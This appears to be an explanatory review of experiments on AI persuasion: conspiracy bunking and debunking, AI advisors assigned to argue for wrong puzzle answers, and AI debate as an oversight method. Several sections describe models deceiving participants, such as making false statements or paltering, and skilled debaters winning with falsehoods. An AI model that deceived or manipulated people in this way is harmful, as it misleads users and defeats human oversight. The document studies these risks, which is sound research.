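The beliefs the model induced were also easy to correct. After the bunking conversation, participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In Study 1, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 17.7, a net drop of about 4 points. Comparing participants' first and last ratings directly gives a larger drop of 5.8 points, probably because the 13.6 figure is adjusted for starting belief. In Study 2, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

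The correction was itself a debunking conversation, and those lower belief by about 12 points in people who haven't just heard the opposite case, so it is not very surprising that belief ended below where it started. Study 4 is more informative because participants in the debunking group also went through the correction. Their beliefs did not go back up, so the correction didn't simply reverse the effect of the first conversation.

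Conditions for the correction were nearly ideal. It came within minutes, from the same kind of AI that had misled participants in the first three studies, and it addressed the specific claims the participant had heard. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never find out. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone in the bunking groups before they left, so nobody knows whether the induced beliefs would have lasted two months, as the reductions in belief did in the 2024 debunking experiments.

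The largest advantage for truth was in what people said they would post. Before and after the conversation in Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Bunking had much less effect with three of the four models. The share willing to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

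In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted participants' posts about three times as far as bunking did, although the two shifted private belief by similar amounts. Even among participants whose own belief had not moved toward the AI's side, debunking affected posts more than bunking did. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories might change its users' beliefs without many of them passing the theories on.

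Participants didn't post anything, however. The researchers argue that participants weren't just trying to please them, because that would have inflated the effects of bunking and debunking alike. But participants could still have understated their willingness to share conspiracy theories. Most people know that sharing them looks bad, and they may be more reluctant to admit to it in a survey than to do it online. The study also left out firm believers, who probably write many of the posts that spread these theories.

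## Does truth win when AI systems argue against each other?

Conspiracy theories are an awkward test of truth's advantage, because researchers first have to decide which ones are false. A physics or probability puzzle has an answer that they can look up, so they can score directly whether a persuader moved someone toward the truth or away from it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 30 puzzles of this kind. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard. (It falls.)

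### A single advisor, right or wrong

Participants chose between two answers to each question and rated their confidence. They got about half the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

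In the third experiment, one AI was right in four conversations in a row and another was wrong in all four. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, both AIs argued for a wrong answer against people who were confidently right, so the results compare the AIs' track records rather than true and false claims. Without feedback, 48% of participants switched to the answer of the AI that had been wrong before, compared with 38% for the AI that had been right. With only 97 participants, that gap could easily be chance. Feedback made the track record matter, and 67% switched for the AI that had been right, compared with 21% for the one that had been wrong.

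To compare true with false claims, the researchers pooled the conversations in which the advisor's record could not have revealed the answer. In the 677 such conversations where participants disagreed with the AI, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The gap was about 1 percentage point when participants had been 50% confident and about 17 points when they had been 90% confident.

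Nearly all of that increase came from people who started with the right answer. Among them, the predicted success rate of an AI arguing for the wrong answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. People who were confidently wrong were almost as easy to correct as people who were unsure.

This analysis was exploratory, but it may help explain why bunking and debunking had equal effects in the conspiracy experiments. Those experiments included only people who were unsure about a theory, and such people may not know enough to resist a bad argument. Confidence doesn't reliably protect people either. Participants gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

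The advantage of correct answers also depended on conversation. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer. Without feedback, they accepted hints that contradicted them 25% of the time when the hint was right and 32% when it was wrong. In full conversations the figures were 81% and 48%, so something in the explanations seems to help people recognize false answers.

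Models sometimes conceded the argument. They did so in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer and in one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, and when the model had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. If concessions are left out of the pooled comparison, the overall truth advantage is no longer quite statistically significant (p = .053), although the effect of confidence gets stronger.

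### Human persuaders

In the fourth experiment, some advisors were other participants. They persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%. Arguing for the right answer seems to have helped the humans more, but the difference between the humans' gap and GPT-5's was not statistically significant, and GPT-5's gap only approached significance.

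People may just be bad at defending what they don't believe. When human advisors had to argue against their original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. GPT-5 showed no sign of this difficulty and never conceded in 702 conversations.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders argued for. Quiz takers picked the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%.

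Those gaps greatly overstate the advantage of truth, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right. The table uses their score as the baseline. Its last two columns divide each gain in accuracy by the share of answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and each loss by the share that would otherwise have been right.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With a truthful persuader | With a deceptive persuader | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
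|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up study, partly different questions) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

In raw points, both models lowered accuracy more when they argued for wrong answers than they raised it when they argued for right ones. Claude, for example, lowered it by 15.1 points and raised it by 12.2. But a group that starts at 70% can gain only 30 points and can lose 70. Relative to the possible change, all three persuaders had a larger effect when they argued for the truth, which fits the finding of Jones and colleagues that people who are right are harder to move. This calculation is rough because the paper's figures don't quite match. With two options, everyone who follows a truthful persuader should also answer correctly, but the paper reports that 89%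 followed Claude and 82% answered correctly. Using the higher figure would make truth's advantage larger.

Quiz takers also grew warier of Claude. Its success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers held roughly steady. The puzzle solvers who got no feedback showed no such caution on their final question. Perhaps the money made Liu and colleagues' quiz takers more attentive.

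### How an AI debate works

In all these conversations, only the listener could challenge the persuader. In an AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. AI safety researchers proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. It rests on the assumption that lying is harder than telling the truth when an opponent can expose the lie.

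The best-known test is now mostly of historical interest because its strongest debater was GPT-4 Turbo. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the researchers assigned each debater one of the two answers to defend. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not.

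Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the debaters read the arguments from earlier rounds and then wrote their own at the same time, in up to 150 words each. They could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI advisor, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. It had 300 words per round, the same total as in the debates. A judge who always believed the advisor would score 50%, no better than guessing.

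| Judge | No help | Single advisor | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both human and AI judges by 28 points compared with having no help. This brought the human judges close to the 89% scored by people in earlier research who could read the story, but the AI judges still fell well short of the 92.5% scored by a model that could read it.

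Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted would work best. This lowered the judge's accuracy when there was a single advisor but raised it in debates. Both debaters became more persuasive, but the one with the right answer improved more, presumably because the story contained more evidence for its side.

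*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate in a setting closer to public disputes. People first recorded whether they thought a factual claim was true, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds or a single GPT-4o consultant. Debate helped them assess the claims. Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, these judges already had opinions, so the result is more relevant to politics or health. However, the researchers gave the models relevant sources to cite, which debaters outside an experiment might lack.

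*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) reports a more pessimistic result, but its design favored the false side. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, under instructions not to use persuasive techniques. Another defended a falsehood in forceful, emotional language and could not admit any doubt. A third model read both answers and picked one. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in which both sides try to persuade a person.

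### When an opponent helps

An opposing AI would be useful partly because it would raise objections that most people keep to themselves or never think of. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The debunking experiment that varied the supposed messenger found little difference, so this may depend on the subject. But pushback was also limited in the puzzle conversations, where only 31% of participants explicitly disagreed with their advisor.

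Objections help only if the judge can tell which ones are sound. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only quotations that software had verified, so a debater who invented evidence was easy to catch. Few arguments about vaccines or tax policy come with such a check. Without one, a false claim and an accurate rebuttal may look like a disagreement between two experts. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, adds that the AIs may not be able to catch each other's lies either.

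Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is even harder to police because each statement can pass a fact-check. When Jones and colleagues had two people label the tactics in a sample of conversations, the two agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic. They had time and a coding guide, which a judge deciding between two accurate but selective accounts would not have. However, only 1.4% of all conversations in the study contained misleading statements without false ones, and AI advisors defending a wrong answer made false statements 94% of the time. Paltering might be more common among models that have to stick to accurate claims.

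A more skilled debater can also win with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, with separate ratings for arguing right and wrong answers. If R is one debater's rating for right answers and W is the opponent's rating for wrong ones, the judge picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400)). Models generally had higher ratings when arguing for right answers, so the right answer usually wins when the debaters are equally skilled. But if the debater arguing for the wrong answer is skilled enough that W exceeds R by 100 points, the judge picks the right answer only 36% of the time.

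### One-sided audiences and unread messages

The accuracy figures for debate come from matches between two copies of the same model, with equal word limits and a judge who had to read both sides. Campaigns have none of these conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumor usually hears one answer, and the side with more money can send more messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, and that Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending.

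Tadepalli mainly argues that all this persuasion seems to have achieved very little. The Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing toward the Republicans. One campaign that sent chatbot text messages got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Foreign influence operations did no better. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT reached a substantial real audience. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed in advance to sit through a long conversation.

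The reply rate is the most important of these figures. If a chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average effect across all the voters contacted would be 0.17 points. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news feature, reports that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, a similarly low rate.

The election result is much weaker evidence. Most of the money went to ads, while the experiments measured conversations. A four-point polling error could also easily hide an effect of a fraction of a point in either direction. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) had already concluded that AI probably doesn't outperform professional persuaders outside the lab, but cautioned that its persuasive ability is harder to measure than its skill at mathematics or cybersecurity.

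Some evidence suggests that the effects also extend beyond questionnaires. In the June 2026 experiments that pitted models against champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This counters the suspicion that participants only say they have been persuaded, but Tadepalli's objection still applies because the donors had agreed to take part in a conversation.

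Attention is less of an obstacle when people start the conversation themselves. Most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, often about things users don't already know. These users resemble the unsure participants in the puzzle experiments, for whom truth had an advantage of about one point. However, users rarely find out whether the answer was right.
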